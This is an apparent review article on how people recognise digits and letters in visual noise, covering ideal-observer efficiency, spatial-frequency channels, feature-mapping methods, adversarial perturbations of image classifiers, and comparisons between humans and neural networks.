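# Human recognition of noisy digits as a guide to robust machine vision

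## What it takes to recognise a digit in noise

Handwritten digit recognition is the task of deciding which numeral, from 0 to 9, an image shows. People do this easily, even when static or smudges hide much of the digit. Image classifiers, which are computer programs that take in an image and return a label, also do it well on clean images, but many fail after alterations that would not confuse a person. Cognitive scientists have studied how people read degraded characters, and designers might be able to use that knowledge to make classifiers more robust, meaning that their answers stay correct when an image changes but the digit remains legible.

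A reader who sees a handwritten 3 still answers "3" when it is moved two pixels to the right, thickened as if by a broader pen, or covered in heavy static. Researchers call a response that stays the same under such changes invariant. Invariance alone is easy to get, since a program that answers "3" to every image has it. It is harder to combine invariance with selectivity, here the ability to tell a 3 from an 8, which may differ only by two short strokes on the left. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, treat the central computational problem of recognition as responding alike to a vast range of images of one object without confusing any of them with images of something else.

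Comparing images pixel by pixel is not enough to recognise a digit that has been shifted or covered in static. Suppose each pixel is 0 (blank) or 1 (ink), and an 8 matches a 3 except for 40 extra pixels of ink. The squared distance between them, the sum of the squared pixel differences, is 40. Moving the 3 sideways by the width of its stroke might clear 60 pixels and ink 60 others, putting it at a squared distance of 120 from the original. Adding static with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image of the 3 would put it at a squared distance of about 196. By this measure, the clean 8 is closer to the clean 3 than either altered 3 is.

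A recogniser needs features, which are measurable properties of an image, such as a stroke ending or a closed loop, that help it identify the digit. *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* describes shape features as the properties that most reliably distinguish an object from others, unlike brightness, contrast and size, which many objects share. A 3 has stroke endings on its left side and an 8 has two closed loops, and up to a point this remains true when the digit moves or thickens. Noise makes both features harder to measure because it can bridge a gap or break a loop.

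Most of the digit studies take their images from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed how MNIST's makers prepared the images. The makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed it in a 28-by-28 frame with its centre of gravity in the middle. Each image therefore consists of 784 grey levels from 0 to 255, which researchers commonly divide by 255 so that 0 is background and 1 is full ink.

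This preparation matters for any claim about robustness because it removes most differences of position and size before the image reaches a classifier. A program can therefore score well on MNIST with little invariance of its own. Yadav and Bottou measured an error rate of about 0.8% for a variant of LeNet5, a neural network design from the 1990s. They also found that a rounding error in the original code leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre, a shift that a human reader would hardly notice. They report that training the network on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test images.

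### Four accounts of invariant recognition

The oldest account that still guides machine design came from recordings in the brains of anaesthetised cats. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 single cells while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. They classed 233 of the cells as simple. A typical simple cell responded to a slit of light at one position and one angle, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually abolished the response or greatly weakened it. They called the other 70 cells complex. These were just as selective for angle but much less selective for position. One responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere within a field 3 degrees across.

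Hubel and Wiesel tentatively proposed that a complex cell gathers its input from many simple cells that share an angle but have staggered positions, so that an edge anywhere in the field excites at least one of them. They also speculated that a displaced form would excite many of the same complex cells, so a cell further up could respond to the form wherever it fell. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, simulated a layered network of this general type on a computer. After repeated exposure to a set of patterns, each cell in the last layer responded to only one pattern, regardless of its position or small changes in its shape or size.

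Later models keep the alternation. DiCarlo and colleagues describe it as a series of AND-like steps, where a unit responds only when several simpler features occur together, followed by OR-like steps, where a unit responds if any one of several similar detectors does. These OR-like steps are called pooling. HMAX, a 1999 model of the visual cortex, pools by taking the largest input, because a sum would mix the wanted feature with whatever else lies in the same region. Convolutional networks, long the standard neural networks for images, apply the same small filters at every position and often pool the results.

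In noise, pooling detectors across positions gives more tolerance to where a stroke falls but less certainty about whether there is a stroke at all. Suppose nine detectors respond to the same stroke in nine neighbouring places, each with random error of standard deviation 1. Where there is no stroke, a single detector reads 0 on average, but the largest of the nine reads about 1.5, and the largest of a hundred would read about 2.5. Averaging the nine avoids this bias and cuts the random error to a third, but it also cuts the response to a stroke in one place to a ninth. If people recognise digits by pooling, they should make errors where chance alignments in the static resemble strokes, and they should do worse when they don't know where the digit will appear.

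A different tradition describes an object by its parts and how they join. Irving Biederman proposed in 1987 that people recognise objects as arrangements of simple solids, such as cylinders and cones. In his theory there are fewer than 36 kinds of solid, and people identify them from properties of edges that survive a change of viewpoint, including parallel lines and shared end points. For characters, the natural parts are strokes. A 3 consists of two bows, one above the other, open to the left and joined in the middle, and this description stays true if the digit moves, grows or thickens. On this view, the location of the noise matters more than its amount. A few dark pixels across the openings of a 3 should do more harm than many along the middle of a bow. The account's weakness is that it provides no procedure for finding the parts in an image, which is most of the task when the digit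 is noisy.

In analysis by synthesis, the viewer has some knowledge of how a hand, a pen and then noise turn a digit into an image, and uses it to judge which digit most plausibly produced this image. The viewer picks the digit d with the highest value of P(image | d) × P(d), the probability of the image given the digit multiplied by how common the digit is. A program that works this way is called a generative classifier. It models what images of each class look like and chooses the class that best explains the input, whereas a discriminative classifier learns only to map images to labels.

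When the noise is independent and bell-shaped at each pixel, finding the digit under which the image is most probable means finding the smallest squared distance between the image and the best-fitting version of each digit. This works where the pixel comparison above failed, because the viewer compares the shifted 3 with an imagined 3 in the same place. The shift then adds nothing to the distance, and most of what the static adds is the same for every candidate and cancels out. With a correct model of both digits and noise, this procedure comes close to the ideal observer, the best possible decision-maker for a given task. Errors should occur on images that another digit could easily have produced, and should become more common when the noise is of a kind the viewer's model does not include. Engineers have built digit classifiers on the same principle.

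Neuroscientists connect such inference with feedback, the signals that run from later visual areas back to earlier ones. DiCarlo and colleagues review proposals in which higher areas combine uncertain evidence of edges and then guide how lower areas process them, which would help when edges are weak or missing. They doubt that rapid recognition requires feedback. Monkeys and people can identify an object at the centre of gaze in less than 200 milliseconds, and DiCarlo and colleagues think the simplest hypothesis is that this happens without signals passing back and forth between areas. But they think feedback probably plays a part in noisy or ambiguous conditions, where perception can change over seconds. Heavily degraded digits may well fall into this category. If so, a model of fast recognition is the wrong one to copy for robustness to noise, even if it describes the reading of clean digits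 well.

The remaining account, the accumulation of evidence, mainly concerns time. Suppose that each moment of looking yields a sample that favours "3" over "8" by an amount μ on average, with random error of standard deviation σ. After n samples the total is nμ on average, with standard deviation σ√n, so the ratio of evidence to error grows with the square root of n, and looking four times as long doubles it. The viewer answers when the total passes a threshold. Noisier digits should therefore take longer, and people in a hurry should make more mistakes.

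Looking longer averages out only errors that vary from moment to moment, such as flickering static or variability in the viewer's own nerve cells. It does not remove a fixed pattern of static on a printed digit, which is the same at every glance. The account describes how the viewer decides but does not specify what the samples measure, so it could be combined with pooled features, strokes, or comparisons against imagined digits.

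### Chance noise and chosen changes

All four accounts come from settings where nobody was trying to fool the viewer. For machines, it matters a good deal whether a change to an image is deliberate. Random noise changes pixels by chance, regardless of the classifier or the digit. Other corruptions, such as blur, low contrast or a bar across the digit, are structured but also involve no attacker. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker chooses in order to make a classifier err.

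An attacker who could change an image without limit could draw a different digit, so researchers cap the size of the change with a norm bound, written ε. An ℓ∞ bound limits how much any single pixel can change but allows every pixel to change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.1 permits a faint grey texture over the whole image. An ℓ0 bound limits the number of changed pixels but not how much each one changes, so a bound of 10 permits ten bright specks. An ℓ2 bound, also common, limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. A robustness claim is incomplete without its bound, because resistance to a grey texture does not guarantee resistance to specks.

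A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, shows how much the effects of random and deliberately chosen noise can differ. It multiplies each of the 784 pixel values by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the image "3" if the total is positive and "8" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, and every pixel receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances add, so the score has a variance of 784 × 0.01 = 7.84. Its standard deviation is the square root of 7.84, which is only 2.8 because most of the small changes cancel one another.

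An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each pixel change. Subtracting 0.1 wherever the weight is +1 and adding 0.1 wherever it is −1 lowers the score by 784 × 0.1 = 78.4. This is 28 times the typical effect of the noise, and the ratio grows as the square root of the number of pixels, here 784. The attacker does not need larger pixel changes than the noise. Noise that adds or subtracts exactly 0.1 at each pixel with equal probability also has a standard deviation of 0.1, and it would produce the same pattern as the attack with a probability of 1 in 2 to the power 784.

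If a clean 3 scores 20, noise would have to shift the score by more than seven standard deviations to change the answer, which in practice never happens. An attacker needs to change each pixel by only about 0.026, or seven of the 255 grey levels, so resistance to chance noise does not imply resistance to an attacker. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows more generally that the score turns into its exact opposite if every pixel moves against it by twice the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that takes 40/784, or about 0.051 per pixel. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker has less freedom, because a blank pixel can gain ink but not lose it. With black-and-white pixels and evenly mixed weights, this would halve the 78.4 to about 39, which is still fourteen times 2.8.

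Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on MNIST. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the clean images. After an attack with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.25, it misclassified 99%, although people can easily read images changed by that much. The pattern the attack added had no recognisable connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

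Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any given image. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether more or less ink in each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction. With ε set to the same bound of 0.25, a maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

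Later work supports the arithmetic more than the explanation. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that, for fully connected networks with random weights, the probability that a step along the gradient changes the answer approaches one as the number of inputs grows. But training changes those weights. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which an image and its attacked version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network's response bent more along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear example proves that an attack can succeed where noise of the same size fails, but it does not fully explain why trained networks are vulnerable.

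Adversarial training is a remedy that uses no knowledge of human vision. The designer repeatedly attacks the classifier during training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight, the maxout network's error under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection. Control networks trained this way still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits when the training noise added or subtracted ε at each pixel, and 90.4% when it took any value between −ε and ε. The 17.9% figure comes from a lenient test, which used the same one-step attack as the training, so a more persistent attacker might cause more errors.

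### From human features to robust machines

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the attacks its designer thought of. Another way to seek robustness is to find out what people use when they read a noisy digit and build that into a machine. This could work because an attacker has to alter a digit visibly when the classifier's weights are on the pixels that distinguish it from other digits. A small change to the linear example shows this. The weight is now 1 on the 40 pixels where the 8 has ink and the 3 has none, and 0 everywhere else, and the classifier answers "8" when the score exceeds 20. A clean 3 scores 0. An attack of 0.1 per pixel raises that score by at most 4, and to reach 20 an attacker has to fill all 40 pixels halfway, which visibly sketches in the missing strokes. Static with a standard deviation of 0.5 typically shifts the score by only about 3.2.

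Strokes in real handwriting do not stay on the same 40 pixels, so the example needs some form of invariance before it becomes a usable classifier. This is why the human solution is of interest. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that adversarial training made a network's weights more localised and easier to interpret. That is mildly encouraging, but it suggests that robustness leads to sensible features, while the proposal depends on sensible features leading to robustness.

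Several steps in the argument need their own evidence, starting with the claim that experiments can identify what people use to recognise digits. Under all four accounts, accuracy should fall as noise increases, so a curve of accuracy against noise cannot distinguish between them. More detailed measurements might, such as which digits people confuse, which parts of the image influence their answers, and how long they take to respond.

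Researchers also have to show that a machine built with a human-like component relies on it in a human-like way. A component borrowed from biology does not necessarily make a machine resistant to attack. Convolutional networks have for decades included a version of the pooling that Hubel and Wiesel proposed, yet an attack by Goodfellow and colleagues raised one such network's error rate to 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

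Any gain in robustness needs separate tests for random noise, other corruptions and adversarial perturbations, because robustness to random noise is a poor guide to robustness against adversarial perturbations. A fair adversarial test must also use attacks built for the new machine with full knowledge of its design, rather than reuse images that fooled an older one.

An attacker can compute a network's gradient, but nobody can do this for a person's visual system, so people who read an attacked digit correctly are resisting an attack designed for a network. The proposal assumes that people would also resist attacks designed for human vision, but ordinary reading doesn't test this, even when the page is noisy.

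## Experiments on people identifying letters and digits in noise

Most experiments on how people identify characters in noise use letters. The experimenter shows a single letter in static and asks which of the 26 it was. Digits consist of the same kinds of strokes, so similar results are likely. A few studies of handwritten numerals provide a check, which is useful because handwriting, unlike a printed alphabet, varies from writer to writer.

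The experimenter usually holds the noise constant and varies the letter's contrast, which is how much its brightness differs from the background's. An observer's threshold is the contrast at which they reach a chosen accuracy, such as 64% correct. This threshold depends on both the observer's ability and the difficulty of the task. Researchers separate the two by calculating how well the ideal observer would do with the same images.

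### The ideal observer and efficiency

In the simplest case, one of two known patterns, s1 or s2, appears with equal probability in white noise, which is drawn independently for each pixel, here from a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. As in analysis by synthesis, the best choice is the pattern with the smaller squared distance from the noisy image. If each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, the boundary between the two answers lies halfway between the patterns, at a distance of ‖s1 − s2‖/2 from each, where ‖s1 − s2‖ is the Euclidean distance between them, the square root of the squared distance.

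Noise causes an error only when it moves the image across that boundary. Only the part of the noise along the line between the patterns can do this, and its standard deviation is σ regardless of the number of pixels. The ideal observer's accuracy is therefore Φ(‖s1 − s2‖/(2σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

In the earlier example, 40 pixels are fully inked in one of the digits 3 and 8 and blank in the other, so the distance between them is √40, or about 6.3. With σ = 2, where the typical noise at a pixel is twice the difference between blank and full ink, the formula gives Φ(6.3/4) = Φ(1.58), and the ideal observer is right about 94% of the time. With σ = 4, it is right about 79% of the time. With σ = 0.5, it errs about once in eight billion images.

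*Why use noise?* (Pelli and Farell, 1999) compares people with the ideal observer using contrast energy, which for a letter is the area of ink multiplied by the squared contrast. Efficiency is the ideal observer's threshold energy divided by the human's. A person who needs three times the ideal observer's contrast needs nine times the energy, so their efficiency is one ninth, or about 11%. Shown the 3 or the 8 at σ = 2, that person would get about 70% right, the same as the ideal observer at σ = 6. The ideal observer gets 94% right at σ = 2.

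Human vision also adds its own noise, partly from the random arrival of light at the eye and partly from nerve cells in the brain. To keep this noise out of the measurement, Pelli and Farell recommend finding one threshold on a blank screen and another in strong noise, then using the difference. If a person needs 2 units of energy on the blank screen and 10 in the noise, and the ideal observer needs 0.8 in the noise, the efficiency is 0.8/(10 − 2), or 10%. The subtraction works because threshold energy rises linearly with the power of the displayed noise. Pelli and Farell knew of no exception to this rule for white noise.

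Pelli and Farell report that efficiency for letters varied only about fivefold while letter height varied by a factor of 600. Efficiency was highest for letters half a degree tall, or about 4 millimetres at a distance of 48 centimetres. It did not depend on whether the letter was at the centre of gaze or off to the side, or on whether it stayed on the screen for 60 milliseconds or 4 seconds. When the static stays the same throughout, the ideal observer gains nothing from a longer look, and apparently people don't either. This suggests that people identify letters mostly by a fast process, at least when the letters are printed.

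Efficiency is similar for digits. In an experiment with numerals in ten people's handwriting, observers had an efficiency of about 10% to 14%, so they needed roughly three times as much contrast as the ideal observer, which matched each image against stored copies of the exact numerals. Nobody can calculate an ideal observer for handwriting in general, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to write each digit. Any efficiency for MNIST digits therefore depends on a model of handwriting, and a poor model would make human efficiency seem higher than it is.

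People are also inefficient at recognizing 3-D objects in noise. In *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995) showed observers a wedge, cone, cylinder or pyramid in static. The objects were drawn from eight viewpoints and appeared as shaded objects, line drawings or silhouettes. Observers' efficiency was below 10%. Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995) interpret this low efficiency as evidence that people fail to use much of the information available in the image, in a companion study titled *Human Efficiency for Recognizing and Detecting Low-pass Filtered Objects*.

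### Detecting a letter feature by feature

The eye's optics do not account for the shortfall. *Preneural limitations on letter identification in central and peripheral vision* (2002) describes an ideal observer that receives the image after the eye's lens and light receptors have degraded it. This model could still read letters about seven times smaller than people can. Much of the loss must therefore happen later, in how the brain uses the eye's signals.

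Denis Pelli's laboratory at New York University looked for the cause by varying the characters. Observers aged 3 to 68 identified briefly shown characters in static, and also words of three and five letters. The alphabets included English, Arabic, Armenian, Chinese, Devanagari, Hebrew and several invented ones. Years of reading made no difference to efficiency, and newcomers to an alphabet matched fluent readers after about 3,000 trials. Efficiency depended mainly on the complexity of the shapes, which the laboratory measured as a character's perimeter squared divided by its ink area.

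A bar 10 units long and 1 unit wide has a perimeter of 22 and an area of 10, so its complexity is 22²/10, or about 48. Doubling its length raises the complexity to about 88. For thin strokes, complexity is roughly proportional to total stroke length divided by stroke width. The laboratory found that efficiency was inversely proportional to complexity, so an alphabet with twice the stroke length per character, at the same width, yields about half the efficiency.

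A simple model produces this result. Suppose a character consists of n features with equal energy. The ideal observer adds up the evidence from all of them and needs a fixed total energy, A, whatever the value of n. A reader who registers a feature only when its own energy exceeds a threshold t needs a total of nt. The reader's efficiency is therefore A/(nt), which halves when the number of features doubles. The laboratory used this relation, together with the ratio between the contrast needed to notice a letter and the contrast needed to name it, to estimate that people identify a letter by detecting about seven features. It inferred this number from thresholds and did not identify the features. The relation also compares whole alphabets, so it does not imply that people read a noisy 1 more efficiently than a noisy 8.

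Pelli, Farell and Moore (2003), in *The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition*, note that efficiency for detecting a striped pattern falls in inverse proportion to the number of stripes. They found that words follow the same rule, even though readers know them so well. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* puts efficiency for short words at roughly 1%, so readers need ten times the contrast that the best procedure would. It factors this into efficiency for a single feature, which is above 20%, and efficiency for combining the features, which must therefore be below 5%.

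The visual system is inefficient because it sets a high threshold for each feature, which keeps out the countless weak features that arise in an image by chance. Innovations Report's *Answer to age old question*, a press account of the word study, compares this process to a radio that suppresses static. As the pooling example showed, the strongest of many detectors can give a high reading from noise alone. But the threshold also excludes weak evidence from real strokes, which the ideal observer would have added up.

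One experiment tested this two-step account more directly by requiring observers to detect a letter's features and then combine them. This requirement roughly halved the ideal observer's efficiency but did not change human performance, which suggests that people normally work in two steps. Practice improved the combining step four times as fast as the detecting step. *Grouping in object recognition* concludes more broadly that people still recognise letters from many simple, independently detected features even after reading a billion letters.

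### The band of detail that people use

Other experiments measured how coarse or fine the useful features are. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, called gratings, of different widths and angles. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance, and for letters a convenient unit is cycles per letter. Low frequencies carry the overall distribution of ink, and high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture.

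Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, adapted a method from hearing research, now known as critical-band masking. The experimenter leaves the letter intact and filters the noise, for example so that it contains only frequencies below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off step by step adds finer noise. The more the observer relies on the frequencies added at a step, the more the threshold rises, so plotting the rise at each step gives the shape of the filter through which the person sees the letter.

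Solomon and Pelli found that people identify letters through a single filter, or channel, identical to the one they use to detect a grating. According to Pelli and Farell, the channel is centred at about 3 cycles per letter for letters one degree tall. It is about 1.5 octaves wide, where an octave is a doubling of frequency, so it runs from roughly 1.8 to 5 cycles per letter. An MNIST digit fits in a box 20 pixels across. If the same channel applies to it, people rely on patterns that repeat every 4 to 11 pixels, which is about the scale of strokes and the gaps between them, and much coarser than differences between neighbouring pixels.

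The channel does not scale exactly with letter size. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* describes measurements with three typefaces and Chinese characters at sizes from 0.07 to 10 degrees. The channel's frequency grew only as the two-thirds power of the stroke frequency. Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) recount in *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes* that Majaj, Pelli, Kurshan and Palomares published the same power law in 2002. Making a letter eight times larger divides the stroke frequency, in cycles per degree, by eight but the channel's frequency by only four, so the reader uses detail twice as fine relative to the letter. Kwon and Legge (2013) report in *Higher-contrast requirements for recognizing low-pass–filtered letters* that Majaj and colleagues found channel frequencies from 1.7 to 7.7 cycles per letter.

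A person can therefore give the same answer to a small 3 and a large 3 while relying on different features. This makes it harder to copy human features into a classifier, because people don't use a single filter that scales with the digit. A classifier with a fixed input size would copy what people do at only one viewing distance.

In critical-band masking experiments, people use a narrow band of frequencies even when every band is present, which is puzzling because other bands also carry information about the letter. Parish and Sperling (1991) filtered the letters as well as the noise, so that observers saw only one of six frequency bands at a time. Efficiency peaked at 42% for the band centred on 1.5 cycles per letter height, far above the figures for unfiltered numerals. Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999), in *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*,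 made similar measurements at centre frequencies from 1 to 70 cycles per object. Oruc and Landy, in *Letter identification*, read the two studies as evidence that all bands carry information about the letter and that people use each band about equally efficiently when it is the only one available.

Studies of handwritten numerals agree only in part. Näsänen and O'Leary (1998), in *Recognition of band-pass filtered hand-written numerals in foveal and peripheral vision*, filtered the digits to bands two octaves wide. Medium frequencies gave the lowest thresholds and the highest efficiency, both at the centre of gaze and away from it. The experiment with ten people's handwriting also used two-octave bands. Efficiency peaked at about 11% for bands centred on 3 to 5 cycles per digit and fell to about 4% at 1.2 and 18 cycles.

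But the unfiltered numerals in that experiment had an efficiency of 10% to 14%, as high as the best band or slightly higher. If people used only one two-octave band, they would waste the rest of an unfiltered digit's energy, and their efficiency should have been lower than with the best band alone. The experimenters concluded that people can use a fairly broad range of frequencies to recognise characters. This is the most direct evidence on digits, and it is a reason not to build a classifier around a single narrow filter because of the letter results. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in method. *Identification of filtered letters in filtered noise* (Scharff and Ahumada, 2002) points out that some studies filter the letters, some the noise, and some both.

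The channel also may not be a mechanism. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, gave an ideal observer one human limitation, the eye's unequal sensitivity to different frequencies, and otherwise let it use all the information in the letter. The model reproduced the frequency that people use most and the width of the band. The preference for medium frequencies could therefore result from the frequencies letters contain and the eye's sensitivity to them, without any filter dedicated to reading. Chung, Levi and colleagues (2002), in *Spatial frequency properties of letter identification in amblyopia*, likewise fitted their measurements with a model that has no narrow channels. Oruc and Landy's results supported the dependence on letter size but not a set of fixed channels.

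The difference matters for robustness because a reader with a fixed filter can't avoid noise in that filter's band, while a reader who weighs all frequencies by their reliability could shift to cleaner ones. People have at least some flexibility of this kind. Kwon and Legge's observers could still identify 80% of letters after blurring had removed everything above 0.9 cycles per letter, well below the usual channel, although they needed more contrast. Young and Smithson, in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions*, note that the measured channel changes when an experimenter filters the letters.

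### Which parts of a character matter

Frequency describes how fine a feature is but not where it is. To locate the useful parts of letters, Fiset, Blais and colleagues (2008), in *Features for identification of uppercase and lowercase letters*, used a method called Bubbles. They covered each letter except for a few randomly placed patches and asked volunteers to name it. Over many trials, patches that reveal a useful part occur more often with correct answers than with wrong ones. Comparing the two sets of trials therefore produces a map of the useful parts without anyone having to decide in advance what the features are.

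Stroke endings were the most important features for both upper-case and lower-case letters, followed by horizontal strokes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why C is not G*. In a follow-up, Fiset, Blais and colleagues (2009) asked four readers to identify 26,000 letters each, and traced the use of features over time by varying when each patch appeared as well as where. The method needs many trials because each one shows only a small sample of the letter.

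The result for stroke endings is encouraging for digits, since stroke endings separate a 3 from an 8 and a 5 from a 6. A test of digital readouts for aircrews at two levels of contrast is consistent with this. People misread 5 more often than the other digits, mostly as 9, and the testers blamed a lack of cues to tell the two apart. But a feature's value depends on the alternatives, so a horizontal stroke that matters among 26 letters may matter less among ten digits. Handwriting also moves or joins stroke endings, so a map made for printed letters cannot be applied directly to MNIST's handwritten digits.

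Bubbles also changes the task, because people who see only fragments must use whatever each one shows, and they may read a complete letter in noise differently. An observer might recognise whole digits by their overall shape and rely on stroke endings only when that shape is hidden. Bubbles will underestimate the importance of features that combine widely separated parts, because random patches seldom reveal those parts together.

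A related method uses the noise to find out what people look for. The experimenter sorts the trials by the observer's answer, averages the noise for each answer, and subtracts one average from the other to get a classification image. If an observer tends to report a letter when the noise darkens a certain pixel, that pixel will be darker in the average for that letter than in the other average.

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed observers white noise with no letter in it. The observers nevertheless firmly believed that they saw the letter S. By comparing the noise that prompted this belief with the noise that did not, Gosselin and Schyns recovered an image of the S that the observers had in mind. Because the screen contained no letter, the shape in this classification image can only have come from the observers.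 A second experiment used the same method with a smile on a face.

Such experiments need many trials. Suppose an observer adds up the ink in 100 pixels that form an S and reports the letter whenever the total is above average, which happens on half of 20,000 trials. At each of those pixels, the average noise on trials where the observer reports an S will differ from the average on the other trials by about 0.16σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Chance produces differences of about 0.014σ, so the S stands out. With 1,000 trials, chance differences grow to about 0.063σ and the letter would be hard to make out. *Internal surface representations approximated by reverse correlation* (Gosselin, Bacon and Mamassian, 2004) used 20,000 trials for each of two observers to apply the same idea to a plus sign in depth that was never there.

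The calculation assumes that the observer looks for an S in one fixed place. An observer who accepts an S anywhere within a small region will respond to different pixels on different trials, so the average will be blurred. A simple classification image is therefore worst at revealing invariance, the property that designers most want to copy. The recovered S is better understood as an average of what influenced the answers than as a picture stored in the brain.

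### Tolerance of some noise and failure in other noise

If people rely on a limited set of features, noise should impair their recognition according to how much it disturbs those features. Suppose for simplicity that a reader of MNIST-sized digits uses only frequencies between 1.8 and 5 cycles per digit. White noise spreads its power evenly over all the frequencies the pixels can carry, up to 10 cycles per digit horizontally and vertically, so about a sixth of its power falls within the reader's band. The rest is visible as static but does little harm.

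If an experimenter confined noise of the same standard deviation to the reader's band, the noise power in that band would be about six times as high. The threshold energy would also rise sixfold, so the digit would need about 2.4 times the contrast. If the noise were instead confined to frequencies above 5 cycles, the digit would be almost as readable as on a clean background. All three kinds of noise change the typical pixel by the same amount, so the standard deviation is a poor guide to difficulty for people, just as it was for the linear classifier under attack.

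Structured clutter causes a different kind of failure from noise. Pelli, Palomares and Majaj (2004) compared noise with crowding, in which neighbouring letters make a letter in peripheral vision unreadable. Noise stops people from detecting features, whereas crowding lets them detect the features but disrupts how they combine them. A high threshold for each feature protects against weak static but doesn't exclude a strong, genuine stroke that belongs to something else. A stray pen mark beside a digit may therefore be more troublesome than static.

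The ideal observer is a better model than people for resisting white noise. It needs about a ninth of the energy that an 11% efficient reader needs, so a designer who expects only white noise and knows the digits exactly should build the ideal observer. Human features would be worth using if they kept working in kinds of noise that the designer had not planned for. The letter experiments provide only slight evidence about this, because most of them vary little besides the strength or frequency of the noise. Researchers have also begun to measure frequency bands and efficiency in neural networks, as in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*.

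An efficiency figure also does not identify the mechanism behind it. *Contrast discrimination in noise* (1987) distinguishes two causes of poor performance: random noise inside the observer and poor use of the information in the image. Subtracting the blank-screen threshold removes constant internal noise, but not internal noise that grows with the static on the screen. Showing people the same noisy image more than once can reveal this remaining noise through inconsistent answers. Later experiments do this with noisy digits.

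Even perfectly consistent observers can have the same efficiency but very different weaknesses. Suppose two observers must tell the 3 from the 8. The sparse observer adds up the ink in only 10 of the 40 pixels where the digits differ. The diffuse observer adds up all 40, plus 120 pixels that are blank in both digits and add only noise. Compared with an ideal observer, who uses exactly the 40 pixels that differ, the sparse observer gets a quarter of the signal and half the noise standard deviation, while the diffuse observer gets the full signal and twice the noise standard deviation. Both therefore have half the ideal signal-to-noise ratio, which gives them an efficiency of 25% and identical accuracy in white noise at every contrast.

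The two observers differ in how vulnerable they are to an attacker. To make the sparse observer read the 3 as an 8, the attacker has to add 0.5 to each of 10 pixels. For the diffuse observer, adding 0.125 to each of the 160 pixels is enough, which looks like faint grey over part of the image. Both changes have the same Euclidean size, about 1.6, but under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.2 only the diffuse observer fails. Classification images could distinguish the two observers by showing which pixels each one uses. No such simple map of pixels exists for human readers, who detect features by threshold and tolerate shifts of position, and measurements of accuracy in random noise don't show whether people are closer to the sparse observer or the diffuse one.

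## People and neural networks tested on the same degraded images

The letter experiments compare people with an ideal observer, which must be given the exact patterns in advance. Designers of image classifiers rarely have those patterns, so comparing people with trained networks is more practical. Researchers give both the same degraded images and the same list of possible answers. Most of these studies use photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, so their results apply to digits only to the extent that the two tasks are alike.

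*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) used a design that later studies adapted. Its photographs came from ImageNet, a collection used to train networks to distinguish 1,000 categories, including over a hundred breeds of dog. People don't naturally use such fine categories, so observers clicked on an icon to choose from 16 everyday ones, such as dog, car and chair. To get a comparable answer from a network, experimenters can add up the probabilities it gives to all the breeds of dog, do the same for the other 15 categories, and choose the category with the largest total.

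Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a burst of noise. The experimenters did this to limit feedback in the brain, because the networks in the study pass signals only from image to answer. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes slower perception, which may be how people read heavily degraded digits.

The basic result is a curve of accuracy against noise level, often summarized by the noise level at which accuracy falls to 50%. Guessing among 16 categories gives 6.25% accuracy. Researchers also compare errors, because two observers with the same curve could fail on different images. A confusion matrix lists how often an observer gives each answer to each kind of object. Entropy measures how evenly an observer uses the answers, from 0 bits if the observer always gives the same one to 4 bits if the observer uses all 16 equally often.

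Some agreement on errors arises by chance. Two observers who are each right on 80% of images will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²) even if their errors are unrelated. Error consistency, a measure that Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) used in *LAION-C*, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If these two observers agreed on 84% of images, they would score (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

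### Networks trained on clean photographs

People have no clear advantage on clean images. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Ho-Phuoc (2018) had 60 students label the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with six students labeling each image. The students averaged 93.9% accuracy, while the best network reached 97.0%.

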